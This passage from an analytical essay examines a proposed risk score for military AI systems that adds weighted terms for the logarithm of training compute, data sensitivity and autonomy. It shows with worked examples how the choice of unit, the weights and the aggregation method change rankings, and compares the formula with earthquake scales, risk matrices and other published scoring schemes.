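The logarithm also turns rapid growth into slow, steady growth. If the training compute of the leading models grows fivefold each year, their compute term rises by 0.70α a year. Over six years, their compute would increase about 15,600-fold and their compute term by 4.2α. With an α of 0.1, that is less than half a point, so an official who watched only the score might think that little had happened.

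A developer's incentives also look odd on this scale. Based on Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of chip rental costs, going from 10^18 to 10^19 operations costs about $6 and going from 10^26 to 10^27 costs about $630 million, yet each increase adds α to the score. If a treaty gave each state a limit on the score of any one system, small projects would use up their allowance while spending almost nothing, and a very large project could double its compute and add only 0.30α to its score.

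### Base and unit

The base of the logarithm in Li and colleagues' formula doesn't affect the risk score as long as the weight α is adjusted to match. A base-2 logarithm, which counts doublings, is about 3.32 times the base-10 logarithm, so a model at 25 in base 10 is at about 83 in base 2. Multiplying α by 0.301 restores the original score.

The unit needs more care. A petaFLOP is 10^15 operations, so measuring compute in petaFLOPs divides C by 10^15 and subtracts 15 from its logarithm:

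α log10(C / 10^15) = α log10(C) − 15α

Measuring compute in petaFLOPs instead of FLOPs lowers every score by 15α and leaves the order of the systems the same. But a system can change legal tier if the boundaries between tiers stay fixed. Suppose that α is 1, the other terms are zero and any system scoring above 20 counts as a banned weapon. The 70-billion-parameter model would be banned with compute measured in FLOPs, where it scores 24.8, but not in petaFLOPs, where it scores 9.8. To ban the same systems under the new unit, the drafters would have to lower the boundary to 5.

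AI researchers also count compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10^15 operations per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. In this unit, the logarithm of YOLOv5s's training compute is about −1.7, so training the detector would lower a weapon's score. A treaty could prevent this by specifying the unit.

The OECD handbook illustrates a similar hazard with temperature. It scores two imaginary countries on temperature and humidity by dividing each figure by the highest one and averaging the results. Between 2003 and 2004, one country's score changes very slightly, rising if the temperatures are in Celsius and falling if they are in Fahrenheit. The direction differs because zero degrees is a different temperature on each scale, and the ratio of two readings is meaningful only if zero means "none".

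log10(C) has an arbitrary zero of the same kind. It equals zero when C is one unit of whatever the drafters chose, so 26 is not "44% more" than 18 in any useful sense. In petaFLOPs the same two systems are at 11 and 3. Subtracting one logarithm from another is safe, because the unit cancels out. Dividing one by another, or multiplying one by something else, is not.

This matters to anyone who would rather multiply compute by autonomy than add them. Take a guided munition with a C of 10^18 and an autonomy of 0.9, and a planning model with a C of 10^26 and an autonomy of 0.5:

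| Unit of C | Munition | Planning model | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | 18 × 0.9 = 16.2 | 26 × 0.5 = 13.0 | Munition |
| PetaFLOPs | 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 | 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 | Planning model |

The ranking reverses once the unit is larger than 10^8 operations. The choice of unit has no military significance, yet the ranking would depend on it. Multiplying autonomy by raw C avoids the reversal, since a change of unit multiplies both products by the same number, but compute would again outweigh everything else. The S-shaped curve also avoids it, because M changes unit along with C. The formula of Li and colleagues avoids it because it is a sum, and a threshold on compute alone avoids it too.

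### From compute to harm

Drafters who use the logarithm of training compute in a risk score commit themselves to the claim that going from 10^18 to 10^19 operations adds as much risk as going from 10^26 to 10^27. In other settings, a researcher can take the logarithm of a skewed indicator, such as city population, for statistical convenience without making a claim about the world.

The scaling laws give this some support, but they describe prediction error. The same reduction in error might increase harm slightly at one point on the scale and enormously at another.

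The best argument for equal steps comes from the S-shaped curves for single tasks. For example, nine dangerous tasks might have midpoints one order of magnitude apart, from 10^18.5 to 10^26.5 operations. A model trained with 10^22 operations can probably do about four of them, one trained with 10^23 about five, and one trained with 10^24 about six. The number of tasks rises linearly with log10(C), even though success at each task follows an S-shaped curve. If every task were equally harmful, risk would rise by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute, as the formula implies.

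Real tasks are unlikely to be so tidy. The ones that need the most compute may also do the most damage, as breaking into a power company's network does more than solving a beginner's hacking exercise. Suppose instead that capability rises by one unit with each tenfold increase in compute, and that each unit of capability multiplies harm by a constant m. Harm, H, is then:

H = H₀ × m^log10(C) = H₀ × C^log10(m)

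H₀ is a constant that sets the scale. The two expressions are equal because m is 10^log10(m), and the exponents can be multiplied in either order. Harm that grows exponentially with capability is therefore proportional to a power of compute. If m is the square root of ten, or about 3.2, harm is proportional to C^0.5.

| Factor by which a tenfold increase in C multiplies harm | Harm is proportional to | Harm at 10^27 operations, relative to 10^18 |
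|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | C^0.18 | 38 times |
| 2 | C^0.30 | 512 times |
| 3.2 | C^0.5 | 32,000 times |
| 10 | C | 1 billion times |

Over the same nine orders of magnitude, log10(C) rises by 50%, from 18 to 27. That percentage depends on the unit. If C is measured in petaFLOPs, the logarithm quadruples, from 3 to 12.

In *Three Observations* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, makes stronger versions of the two assumptions behind this calculation. He writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the value of steady gains in intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". If harm behaved like that, m would rise along the scale. Successive tenfold increases in compute might multiply the harm by two, then four, then eight, and harm would eventually outgrow any fixed power of C. But Altman is writing about economic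 value and offers no measurements. The essay uses the claim to explain why investment should keep growing exponentially, which is also what OpenAI needs from its investors. Its "resources" include data and the compute used to run the model, neither of which is in C.

Others doubt that the curve rises so reliably, and nobody has measured m for military AI. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf and colleagues describe the idea that more compute brings unforeseen capabilities, and therefore new risks, as an unproven hypothesis.

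α probably has no single value. Another participant in the forum discussion says that the returns to intelligence vary by task, from less than proportional to exponential, and that some tasks are practically impossible below a certain level of intelligence. Terminal guidance has less than proportional returns. If a drone already hits its target 75% of the time, a perfect model could increase the number of hits by at most a third, however much compute was used to train it. Intrusion into a hardened network is closer to a task that requires a minimum level, since an attacker who completes nine steps out of ten may get nothing. A formula with a single α gives both kinds of task the same gain from each tenfold increase in training compute.

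### Lessons from earthquakes

Earthquake magnitude is the most familiar logarithmic score. *What Earthquake Maps Should Really Look Like*, a National Geographic article, explains that a magnitude 8 earthquake looks ten times larger than a magnitude 7 on a seismometer but releases more than 30 times as much energy. The usual factor is 10^1.5, or about 32. One step on the scale therefore corresponds to different multiples for the seismometer reading and the energy, and seismologists know how to convert between them. In the compute term, log10(C) is comparable to the seismometer reading, but the conversion to harm is missing.

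The Open University points out that the strongest earthquakes aren't necessarily the most devastating, because damage also depends on depth, population density, soil and how well houses are built. A shallow earthquake under a crowded city can kill more people than a much stronger one far below the sea. The damage a military AI does similarly depends on the target's defences and the weapon attached to the model.

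People also misread the scale itself. National Geographic criticises earthquake maps, including those of the United States Geological Survey, on which dot size grows with the magnitude number rather than the force of the earthquake. On such a map, a magnitude 8 looks only slightly bigger than a magnitude 7. A bar chart of AI systems by log10(C) would mislead a diplomat in the same way, because the bar for GPT-6 Astra would be only one and a half times as tall as the bar for YOLOv5s.

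### Averages and totals

An arms control body would want to compare whole arsenals as well as single systems, but averaging logarithms is a poor way to compare arsenals. Suppose one country has 99 small detectors, each trained with 10^18 operations, and one model trained with 10^27. Another has 100 models, each trained with 10^19 operations.

| | 99 small detectors and one very large model | 100 medium detectors |
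|---|---|---|
| Average of log10(C) | 18.09 | 19.00 |
| Total C | 10^27 | 10^21 |
| Total harm, if harm is C^0.5 | 3.2 × 10^13 | 3.2 × 10^11 |

The second country looks more dangerous by the average, but the first has used a million times as much compute and, if harm is proportional to C^0.5, could do about a hundred times as much harm. The first country's one large model used a billion times as much compute as a detector, but the logarithm of its compute is only one and a half times as large, so the model has almost no effect on the average.

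The energy of earthquakes adds up in the same lopsided way. By The Open University's figures, one earthquake of magnitude 8 releases as much energy as about 3 million of magnitude 4. (This assumes that each step in magnitude multiplies the energy by 40. The more usual factor of 32 gives about 1 million.) A geologist who averaged the magnitudes of a year's earthquakes would learn very little about the energy they released.

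Adding up the logarithms of different systems gives a misleading total. Two small detectors would total 36 points and the very large model only 27. A state under a cap on its total score could therefore scrap two detectors, train the large model and report a reduction of 9 points. Negotiators who traded systems by score would make the same mistake.

Uncertainty about a single system causes a similar error. Suppose analysts think that a classified training run used either 10^24 or 10^26 operations, with equal probability. The average of the logarithms is 25, which corresponds to 10^25 operations. But if harm is proportional to C^0.5, the average harm is 74% higher than the harm from a run of that size, because the larger run would raise harm by more than the smaller run would lower it. If harm is proportional to C, the average is about five times as high. An analyst who reports only the middle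 of the logarithmic range will understate the expected harm, and the error grows as the range widens.

Other fields have found ways round this. BVES, a Californian electricity company, grades the impact of a possible event from 0 to 7 in its wildfire planning, where each level from 1 upwards is ten times as bad as the one before. To calculate a risk score, it turns the levels back into amounts and only then applies the weights:

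Risk = frequency × sum of (weight × 10^impact)

The company treats an event expected once every one to three years as happening 0.57 times a year. At that frequency, a level 4 impact with a weight of 1 scores 5,745, and a level 5 impact with the same weight scores 57,446. Because the company converts levels to amounts before adding them, it takes ten level 4 impacts to equal one at level 5. If it had simply added the levels, two level 4 impacts would have outweighed one at level 5.

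Astronomers follow the same principle on the Palermo Scale, which rates the danger from asteroids that might hit the Earth. Milani, Valsecchi and Yeomans proposed it with colleagues in 2002. An astronomer estimates the probability of a particular impact, then divides it by the background chance that any object with at least as much energy will hit the Earth in the time remaining. The logarithm comes last:

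PS = log10(probability / (background frequency × years remaining))

A score of 0 means the particular impact is as likely as the background, and −2 means it is a hundredth as likely. To combine several possible impacts, astronomers undo the logarithms, add the results and take the logarithm again. Two possible impacts that each score −2 have relative risks of 0.01, which add up to 0.02, or about −1.7 on the scale.

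The scale avoids most of the trouble with log10(C). Its zero has a physical meaning, so it doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of unit. It also takes the logarithm of a complete estimate of relative risk, which already includes the event's likelihood and size. Li and colleagues take the logarithm of one component and then add the others, so exponentiating the final score would not give an amount of risk unless they had chosen the weights for that purpose.

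### What a reader can take from the score

The score is safest to use for ranking systems with the same data sensitivity and autonomy, because a system with more compute then always ranks higher, with or without the logarithm.

When the other terms differ, the ranking can depend on the choice of the logarithm. Suppose that α is 0.1, γ is 1 and the data terms are equal. A munition with a C of 10^18 and an autonomy of 0.9 scores 1.8 + 0.9, or 2.7. A planning model with a C of 10^24 and an autonomy of 0.4 scores 2.4 + 0.4, or 2.8, and ranks higher. If the logarithm is replaced with C^0.1, rescaled so that the compute term still runs from 1.8 at 10^18 operations to 2.7 at 10^27, the planning model's compute term drops to 2.19 and its score to 2.59, so the munition ranks higher. Both functions compress the range of compute values and give more compute a higher score. To defend the first ranking,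 a drafter would therefore have to explain why each tenfold increase in compute should add the same amount to the score.

A more ambitious reading treats R as the logarithm of harm. Raising 10 to the power of R gives:

10^R = C^α × 10^(β·D_sens) × 10^(γ·A_ind)

OECD describes the general rule that adding the weighted logarithms of several indicators is equivalent to multiplying the indicators, each raised to the power of its weight. On this reading, a difference of one point between two systems means ten times the harm, and α is an exponent that researchers have to estimate. If harm is proportional to C^0.5, α must be 0.5. The other weights also become factual claims, because a one-point rise in autonomy would multiply harm by 10^γ. Seismologists could check their conversion against measured energy, but a treaty body would need records of harm from many military systems, and the exponent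 it found for cyberattack models might be useless for drones.

The score is most misleading when someone treats it as an amount of expected harm. Suppose an inspectorate divides its time between a very large model, whose compute term is 27, and a small detector, whose compute term is 18, in proportion to those terms. The model gets 60% of the time. If harm were proportional to C^0.5, it should get 99.997%. But if the detector were guiding thousands of munitions while the model translated diplomatic cables, the inspectorate would have good reason to spend most of its time on the detector.

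## Combining compute with data sensitivity and autonomy

Whether a guided munition gets a higher risk score than a large language model depends on the weights as well as the logarithm. Li and colleagues give neither weights nor scored examples, so the values for the three systems here are invented. Data sensitivity and autonomy both range from 0 to 1.

| System | C | Data sensitivity | Autonomy |
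|---|---|---|---|
| Drone guidance model, which finds and attacks vehicles after losing its radio link | 10^18 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Staff model, a large language model that drafts and summarises documents | 10^26 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Weapons director, a large language model that assigns targets while an officer can veto its choices | 10^26 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

With every weight at 1, the drone model scores 18 + 0.8 + 0.9, or 19.7. The staff model, an office assistant, scores 26.6, and the weapons director scores 27.5. No change in the sensitivity and autonomy ratings could put the drone model above the staff model, because the staff model leads by 8 points on compute and those two ratings can add at most 2.

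Suppose the drafters first rescale the logarithm of compute so that it runs from 0 at 10^18 operations to 1 at 10^27. The drone model's compute term is then 0, and each language model's is 8/9, or 0.89. Averaging the three terms gives 0.57 for the drone model, 0.50 for the staff model and 0.80 for the weapons director. The drone model now ranks above the staff model, though neither system has changed.

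Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, explain how equal weights can give terms very unequal influence. They imagine a university dean who averages staff members' scores for publications, teaching and administration. If the publication scores have seven times the variance of the others, and the three are uncorrelated, publications account for 78% of the variation in the average. Teaching and administration account for 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6% for each of these, but the three shares have to add up to 100%.)

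If systems are spread evenly over nine orders of magnitude of compute, and their data sensitivity and autonomy ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 1, log10(C) has 81 times the variance of either rating. If every weight in the risk formula is 1 and the terms are uncorrelated, compute accounts for 81/83 of the variation in the risk score R, or about 98%.

### What a weight means in a sum

The weights determine how much a change in one factor counts relative to a change in another. Raising autonomy from 0 to 1 adds γ to the score, and a tenfold increase in compute adds α, so full autonomy counts as much as γ/α orders of magnitude of compute. With every weight at 1, that is one order of magnitude. In the rescaled average it is nine, because the compute term spreads the same weight over nine orders of magnitude. Drafters could describe both versions as "equally weighted". If β equals γ, the drone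 model scores higher than the staff model once γ/α exceeds about 7.3.

An exchange rate of one would be very lenient toward autonomous weapons. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, developers need only a tenth as much after about 27 months. A state could then replace a fully supervised model with an equally capable, fully autonomous one without raising its risk score, because the drop in compute would offset the added autonomy.

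Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, prove the general rule. Take a score that adds up several indicators, each multiplied by its weight w. If indicator j falls by one unit, the score drops by w_j. To restore it, indicator r must rise by S units:

w_r × S = w_j, so S = w_j / w_r

S is the same for every system, however dangerous it is. Munda and Nardo show that weights in a sum cannot express how important each indicator is, although the people who choose them usually think they do. The weights set exchange rates between indicators. Unlike importance, these rates depend on the measuring scales. For example, if drafters extended the compute scale to 10^30 to leave room for future models and kept equal weights, full autonomy would be worth 12 orders of magnitude of compute instead of nine, even though nobody had changed their mind about autonomy.

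According to Munda and Nardo, the consistent way to set weights is to find pairs of cases that people consider equal. For a military score, experts would name pairs of equally dangerous systems, and two pairs are enough to fix the ratios between three weights. Suppose they judge that a system with 10^18 operations and an autonomy of 0.9 is as dangerous as one with 10^24 operations and an autonomy of 0.3, if the data terms are equal. Then 0.6γ = 6α, so γ is 10α. Suppose they also judge that, with equal autonomy, 10^20 operations and a data sensitivity of 0.9 match 10^22 operations and a sensitivity of 0.4. Then 0.5β = 2α, so β is 4α. If the weights must add up to 1, α is 0.067, β is 0.267 and γ is 0.667.

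With these weights the drone model scores 2.01 and the staff model 1.97, so a slightly different answer from the experts could reverse their order. The questions are also hard to answer, because few officers could name the amount of compute that exactly offsets closer supervision, even though most could say whether autonomy worries them more than data sensitivity does.

### How far the ranking depends on the weights

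The table uses the rescaled compute term and weights that add up to 1.

| Weights for compute, data and autonomy | Drone model | Staff model | Weapons director |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| One third each | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

Raising the weight on compute from 33% to 40% puts the staff model ahead of the drone model. But the weapons director never ranks below the staff model, because the two have equal compute scores and the weapons director scores higher on both data sensitivity and autonomy. Negotiators could accept this second comparison without agreeing on any weights.

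For the other pairs, a treaty body could report how often each system ranks higher as the weights vary. The OECD recommends recalculating a composite score with different plausible weights to see how much the ranking changes. If every combination of weights is equally likely, the drone model outranks the staff model in about 61% of them and the weapons director in about 18%. A state with many drones would object to the first ranking, and about 39% of the combinations would support its objection.

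### Sums, products and gates

In a sum, a low value on one term offsets a high value on another. Munda and Nardo give the example of an environmental index in which clean air makes up for a loss of drinking water. Retraining the drone model on public photographs might lower its data sensitivity from 0.8 to 0.2, which would reduce its rescaled average from 0.57 to 0.37. But if the retrained model worked as well, the drone would still attack the same vehicles without supervision.

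Other ways of combining the terms treat the three systems very differently:

| System | Average | Product | Lowest term | Highest term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone model | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Staff model | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| Weapons director | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.89 |

Multiplying the factors suits a harm that requires all of them at once. Military harm doesn't require a large training run, but the drone model still scores zero because its compute term is zero. Taking the lowest term also gives zero. This result depends on where the drafters start the compute scale. If they start it at 10^15 operations instead of 10^18, the drone model's product rises to 0.18, more than twice the staff model's.

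Multiplication also gives the most credit for improving features that are already the safest. The OECD points out that when an index multiplies its indicators, countries gain most by raising their lowest ones. That is useful in an index of national performance, where the lowest indicators are weaknesses, but in a risk score the lowest indicators are the safest features. Even with a compute term above zero, closer supervision that cut the staff model's autonomy from 0.2 to 0.1 would halve its product, while cutting the drone model's autonomy from 0.9 to 0.8 would reduce its product by only 11%.

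Taking the highest term avoids missing the drone. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) uses this rule to decide who may have access to an AI system. It rates systems on capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in the field of use, and purpose and safety. Each rating points to one of three tiers, and the highest tier applies. Training compute sets "a floor, not a ceiling", so a high count can raise a system's tier but a low count can't lower it. The drone model would reach the top tier because it is for operational use in defence. The staff model would probably reach it too, because its compute is close to that of the leading models, and the rule would then not distinguish the weapon from the office assistant.

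A gate is a narrower version of the same idea. For example, a treaty could put every weapon with an autonomy rating of 0.7 or more in the top tier and use the score only for the rest. The drone model and the weapons director would go there automatically, but the staff model would not. The gate would also cover Israel's Harpy, which has no training compute. Its main weakness is that one rating decides the outcome, so states would design or describe their weapons to be rated 0.69. It could also put defensive systems in the top tier. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) notes that automated network defences often have no real-time override, because they are valuable for reacting at machine speed.

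Munda and Nardo favour a method in which weights can express importance. It compares systems in pairs, and each term's weight goes to the system that scores higher on that term. The system with more total weight ranks higher. With equal weights, the drone model ranks above the staff model because it scores higher on two of the three terms. But the method ignores the size of each difference, so a gap of eight orders of magnitude counts the same as a gap of 1%. The results can also be circular, with a first system beating a second, the second beating a third and the third beating the first.

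### Whether the terms overlap

Developers tend to give more capable models more autonomy because those models make fewer mistakes and need less checking. If compute raises capability, a score that includes both compute and autonomy may partly count the same thing twice. In their example of the dean, Paruolo and colleagues average three indicators with the same scale and equal weights. Two of the indicators have a correlation of 0.7, and the third is uncorrelated with either. The average has a squared correlation of 0.66 with each of the first two and only 0.23 with the third. If compute and autonomy were the correlated pair, data sensitivity would have about a third of the influence of either.

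For military systems as a whole, however, the correlation between compute and autonomy could be negative, because small guidance models often act alone while very large models are usually used in staffed headquarters. If that correlation is −0.5, the same calculation gives a squared correlation of 0.5 for data sensitivity and 0.125 each for compute and autonomy. Compute and autonomy partly cancel out, so data sensitivity largely determines the ranking. Nobody has published the three values for a set of real military systems, so even the sign of the correlation is a guess.

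A correlation alone doesn't prove double counting. OECD discusses an index of electronic business in which the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. The two indicators might measure different things, so an analyst has to consider what each one means as well as the statistics. In the risk formula, whether autonomy double counts capability depends on how the drafters define autonomy. A_ind overlaps with capability if it measures how long a model can work without help. If it instead measures what the armed forces permit the system to do without approval, it adds new information, because an army can keep a very capable model under close supervision.

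Toh and Jain's five-level autonomy scale mixes what a system is permitted to do with what it is able to do. At level 2, a system carries out plans with human checkpoints, which depends on permission. At level 4, it can acquire resources, start other agents or change its own deployment, which depends partly on ability. A treaty would do better to rate only permission and leave ability to the capability term, though inspectors would find it hard to check what a commander permits in wartime.

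### Ranks that look like numbers

Data sensitivity and autonomy have no natural unit, so inspectors would probably choose from a short list of levels. Organisations have long done the same with risk matrices, tables that turn ratings of frequency and severity into a priority. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. They can give two risks of very different sizes the same rating, or rate the smaller risk higher. When frequency and severity are negatively correlated, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random ones.

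Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example from Cox based on an American military safety standard. One fault spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the larger spill gets a higher severity rating and therefore a higher priority, even though the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

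Ranks give only an order, so the gap between levels 1 and 2 may be much larger or smaller than the gap between levels 3 and 4. Krisper warns that adding or multiplying ranks therefore has no defined meaning, even when the labels have been replaced with numbers. The choice of numbers can change which system ranks higher. Suppose one system has a rescaled compute term of 0.2 and the highest of five autonomy levels, while another has a compute term of 0.8 and the middle level. With evenly spaced levels (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), the totals are 1.2 and 1.3, so the second system ranks higher. With levels that double each time (1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1), the totals are 1.2 and 1.05, so the first ranks higher.

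Car makers use a method similar to the disarmament formula. Under the international safety standard ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard for severity, exposure and controllability, add the ranks, and turn the total into a safety class. All three scales are roughly logarithmic, whereas Li and colleagues take the logarithm of only one term. Krisper criticizes the car standard as ambiguous because engineers can rate exposure by how often a situation occurs or by how long it lasts, and the choice can change the result. Moving a borderline case down one class can halve the product's development work.

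Autonomy is ambiguous in the same way. A pilot might pick a drone's target and leave the last 500 metres of flight to its computer. An inspector might rate this drone's autonomy at 0.3 based on the choice of target, or 0.9 based on the final approach. If its other values match the drone model's, the drone's average score is 0.37 with the lower rating and 0.57 with the higher one. The staff model's score of 0.50 falls between them.

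Krisper recommends replacing ranks with measured quantities and probability distributions. That works for fuel leaks, which engineers can measure, but a treaty body has no record of how often military AI systems cause a given harm. Its distributions would so come from the same experts who would otherwise choose the ranks, though the experts would at least have to state how unsure they were.

### How other schemes choose their weights

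Two recent scoring schemes also use weighted sums, and both papers state openly that their numbers have little support. Nayak and colleagues score how much control people have over a cyber weapon. They weight five factors: how well the deploying state understands the weapon (0.25), how well it can predict the weapon's behaviour (0.25), how well it can stop the weapon (0.30), how much time it has to intervene (0.10) and how well it can audit the weapon afterwards (0.10). A higher score means more human control, and compute is not an input.

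The pass mark depends on two further assumptions. One is that the expected military advantage must be at least 15 times the civilian harm, a figure that no court has adopted. The other is the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian, here 0.85. The calculation is:

0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × (1 − 1/15) = 0.875

All eleven documented operations in the study fail, with scores from 0.19 to 0.66. They would fail whatever the weights, because each falls short on all five ratings. But a system could pass when it should fail. A weapon rated 0.6 for the ability to stop it and perfect on everything else would score 0.88, although the standard for stopping it is 0.93. Nayak and colleagues therefore require a separate check on each rating, which amounts to adding gates to the sum.

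Nayak and colleagues call the weights and pass mark "illustrative, not fitted" and say that no labelled dataset exists for fitting them. They used three instances of a large language model, instead of a human panel, to apply the scoring rules. The instances agreed closely, but copies of one model are likely to share the same errors. The instances scored a hypothetical well-governed defensive system between 0.80 and 0.82, below the pass mark, whereas Nayak and colleagues had given it 0.91. This system was the study's only example of one that passes, so whether any example passes depends on who does the scoring.

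Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, had more data. They sorted more than 1,200 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, into 29 kinds of vulnerability. They rate each kind for likelihood and impact, multiply the two ratings, convert the result to a value between 0 and 1, and give it a weight of 0.35. Five other ratings, including legal oversight and remaining risk, share the other 0.65. The incident data help set the likelihoods but not the weights, which they present as defaults that users can change.

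In their main example, a public chatbot, the five other ratings are the same for every vulnerability and add 0.4375 to each score. A vulnerability with a likelihood of zero therefore still scores 0.438. One with the maximum likelihood and impact scores 0.770, so none can reach the "Critical" tier, which starts at 0.85. Similarly, if most systems in a military score had similar data ratings, the data term would barely affect the ranking but could move every system up a tier.

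Muhammad and colleagues also ran simulations that varied the ratings slightly, and most of the scores they report had a standard deviation of about 0.01. The simulations kept the weights fixed, so this figure leaves out any uncertainty about the weights. Some of the reported results also conflict with the formula. Muhammad and colleagues report that lowering the remaining-risk rating from 0.60 to 0.55 often raised a score by 0.02 to 0.03, but according to the formula the score should fall by 0.0075. The limitations they list include under-reported incidents, bias towards certain regions and sectors, and impact ratings that still rely heavily on expert judgement.

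| Scheme | How it combines ratings | Role of compute | Basis of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Weighted sum | One of three terms | No weights given |
| Nayak and colleagues | Weighted sum, with a check on each rating | None | Authors' judgement, informed by law and earlier studies |
| Muhammad and colleagues | Weighted sum | None | Incident counts for likelihood, default weights |
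| Toh and Jain | Highest tier | Can raise a tier but not lower it | No numerical boundaries of their own |

### Where better weights could come from

Expert judgement is the easiest source of weights to organise. In one common method, each expert divides 100 points among the indicators. The OECD considers this suitable for up to 10 or 12 indicators, and there are only three here. But experts using this method rate how important each term is, and Munda and Nardo show that importance is the wrong basis for weights in a sum. It would be better to ask experts for pairs of equally dangerous systems. Nayak and colleagues designed a two-round panel of 8 to 15 specialists in law, AI governance and military or emergency response, but have not run it. They found no published weights for their five ratings. They cite a 2023 study by Verdiesen and Dignum, in which panels from the military, foreign policy,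 industry and non-profit groups most often chose human oversight, predictability and accountability as the values that matter in autonomous weapons. That result supports including an autonomy term but doesn't give a value for γ.

Fitting the weights to recorded harm would be more objective. If R is meant to be the logarithm of harm, an analyst could collect incidents, estimate C, D_sens and A_ind for each system involved, and find the weights that best predict the harm. The eleven cyber operations are too few and too old for this. Stuxnet and NotPetya, for example, were conventional programs with no training compute. The AI Incident Database is much larger, but it mostly covers civilian failures such as discrimination and false information.

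Even a good military dataset would describe only past wars. Krisper mentions an Austrian employment service that fitted weights to historical data and predicted lower job prospects for women, because the data reflected existing bias. Weights fitted to the drone war in Ukraine would probably make compute look harmless, since the weapons there need so little of it. They would not account for language models that only recently became able to break into hardened networks.

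The remaining option is to negotiate the weights, as the parties to a treaty would do anyway. The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements" but doesn't think this invalidates a composite score, as long as its makers are open about how they chose them. But it warns that international comparisons often lack an agreed policy on which to base the weights.

One method in the handbook lets each country choose the weights that suit it best. This reduces arguments in an index of national performance, but it would make a disarmament score useless. The owner of the drone model would put all the weight on compute and score 0, and the owner of the staff model would put it all on autonomy and score 0.2. It would be more practical for states to first agree on how a dozen example systems should rank, and then look for weights that produce that order. If no weights did, a weighted sum would be the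 wrong rule.

### Repairs and their costs

The simplest repair is to adjust compute for the date of training, which would add 1.35 to the logarithm over three years at the central estimate of progress. This matters because, as Pilz, Heim and Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cheaper training lets more actors reach a given level of performance and lets each actor reach a higher level than before. The adjustment would keep newly capable states from falling below an old boundary, without changing the scores of existing systems.

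Adjusting for algorithmic progress would add another disputed number. Estimates of this progress in language models over three years range from about 0.8 to 2.2 orders of magnitude. If full autonomy is worth nine orders of magnitude, the difference between the low and high estimates equals about 0.16 on the autonomy scale. States would also have a reason to overstate a model's age.

Separate scales for general-purpose and task-specific models would stop the drone model from scoring zero on compute. If the general scale runs from 10^22 to 10^27 operations and the task-specific scale from 10^15 to 10^21, the drone model's compute term becomes 0.5 and its average 0.73, while the staff model's compute term becomes 0.8 and its average 0.47. This assumes that 10^18 operations in a detector are as worrying as about 10^24.5 in a language model, and no experiment supports that equivalence. A developer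 could also add a simple text interface to a detector, which might get it classed as general-purpose and bring its compute term back to zero. Since training compute is such a poor guide to which detector is more dangerous, drafters might do better to leave it out for task-specific models and rely on the other terms.

Where test results exist, they could replace compute. Toh and Jain list compute, general benchmarks and tests of dangerous capabilities in increasing order of accuracy and cost, and want the dangerous-capability tests to count most at the boundary of the top tier. For the drone model, inspectors would measure how often it finds the right vehicle in realistic footage. But its owner would refuse the test if refusing meant a compute term of zero. A treaty could discourage this by giving untested weapons the maximum capability score, which would raise the drone model's average to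 0.90. Some states would then have to either accept a high score or show an adversary how to defeat their weapon.

Finally, inspectors could report each score as a range. Suppose they know compute to within half an order of magnitude and most ratings to within 0.1, but can only place the drone model's autonomy between 0.3 and 0.9. With equal weights and the original rescaling, the weapons director scores between 0.71 and 0.88, the staff model between 0.41 and 0.58, and the drone model between 0.33 and 0.62. The weapons director ranks first because its whole range is above the other two, but the staff and drone models can't be ranked against each other because their ranges overlap.

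A range shows uncertainty better than a single score, but a legal tier requires a yes or no. If the boundary were at 0.6, the drone model's range would extend to both sides of it. Classifying systems by the lower end of the range would reward secrecy, since a state could reduce that number by withholding information. Using the upper end would encourage disclosure, but it would place some harmless systems in the weapons tier until their owners agreed to an inspection.
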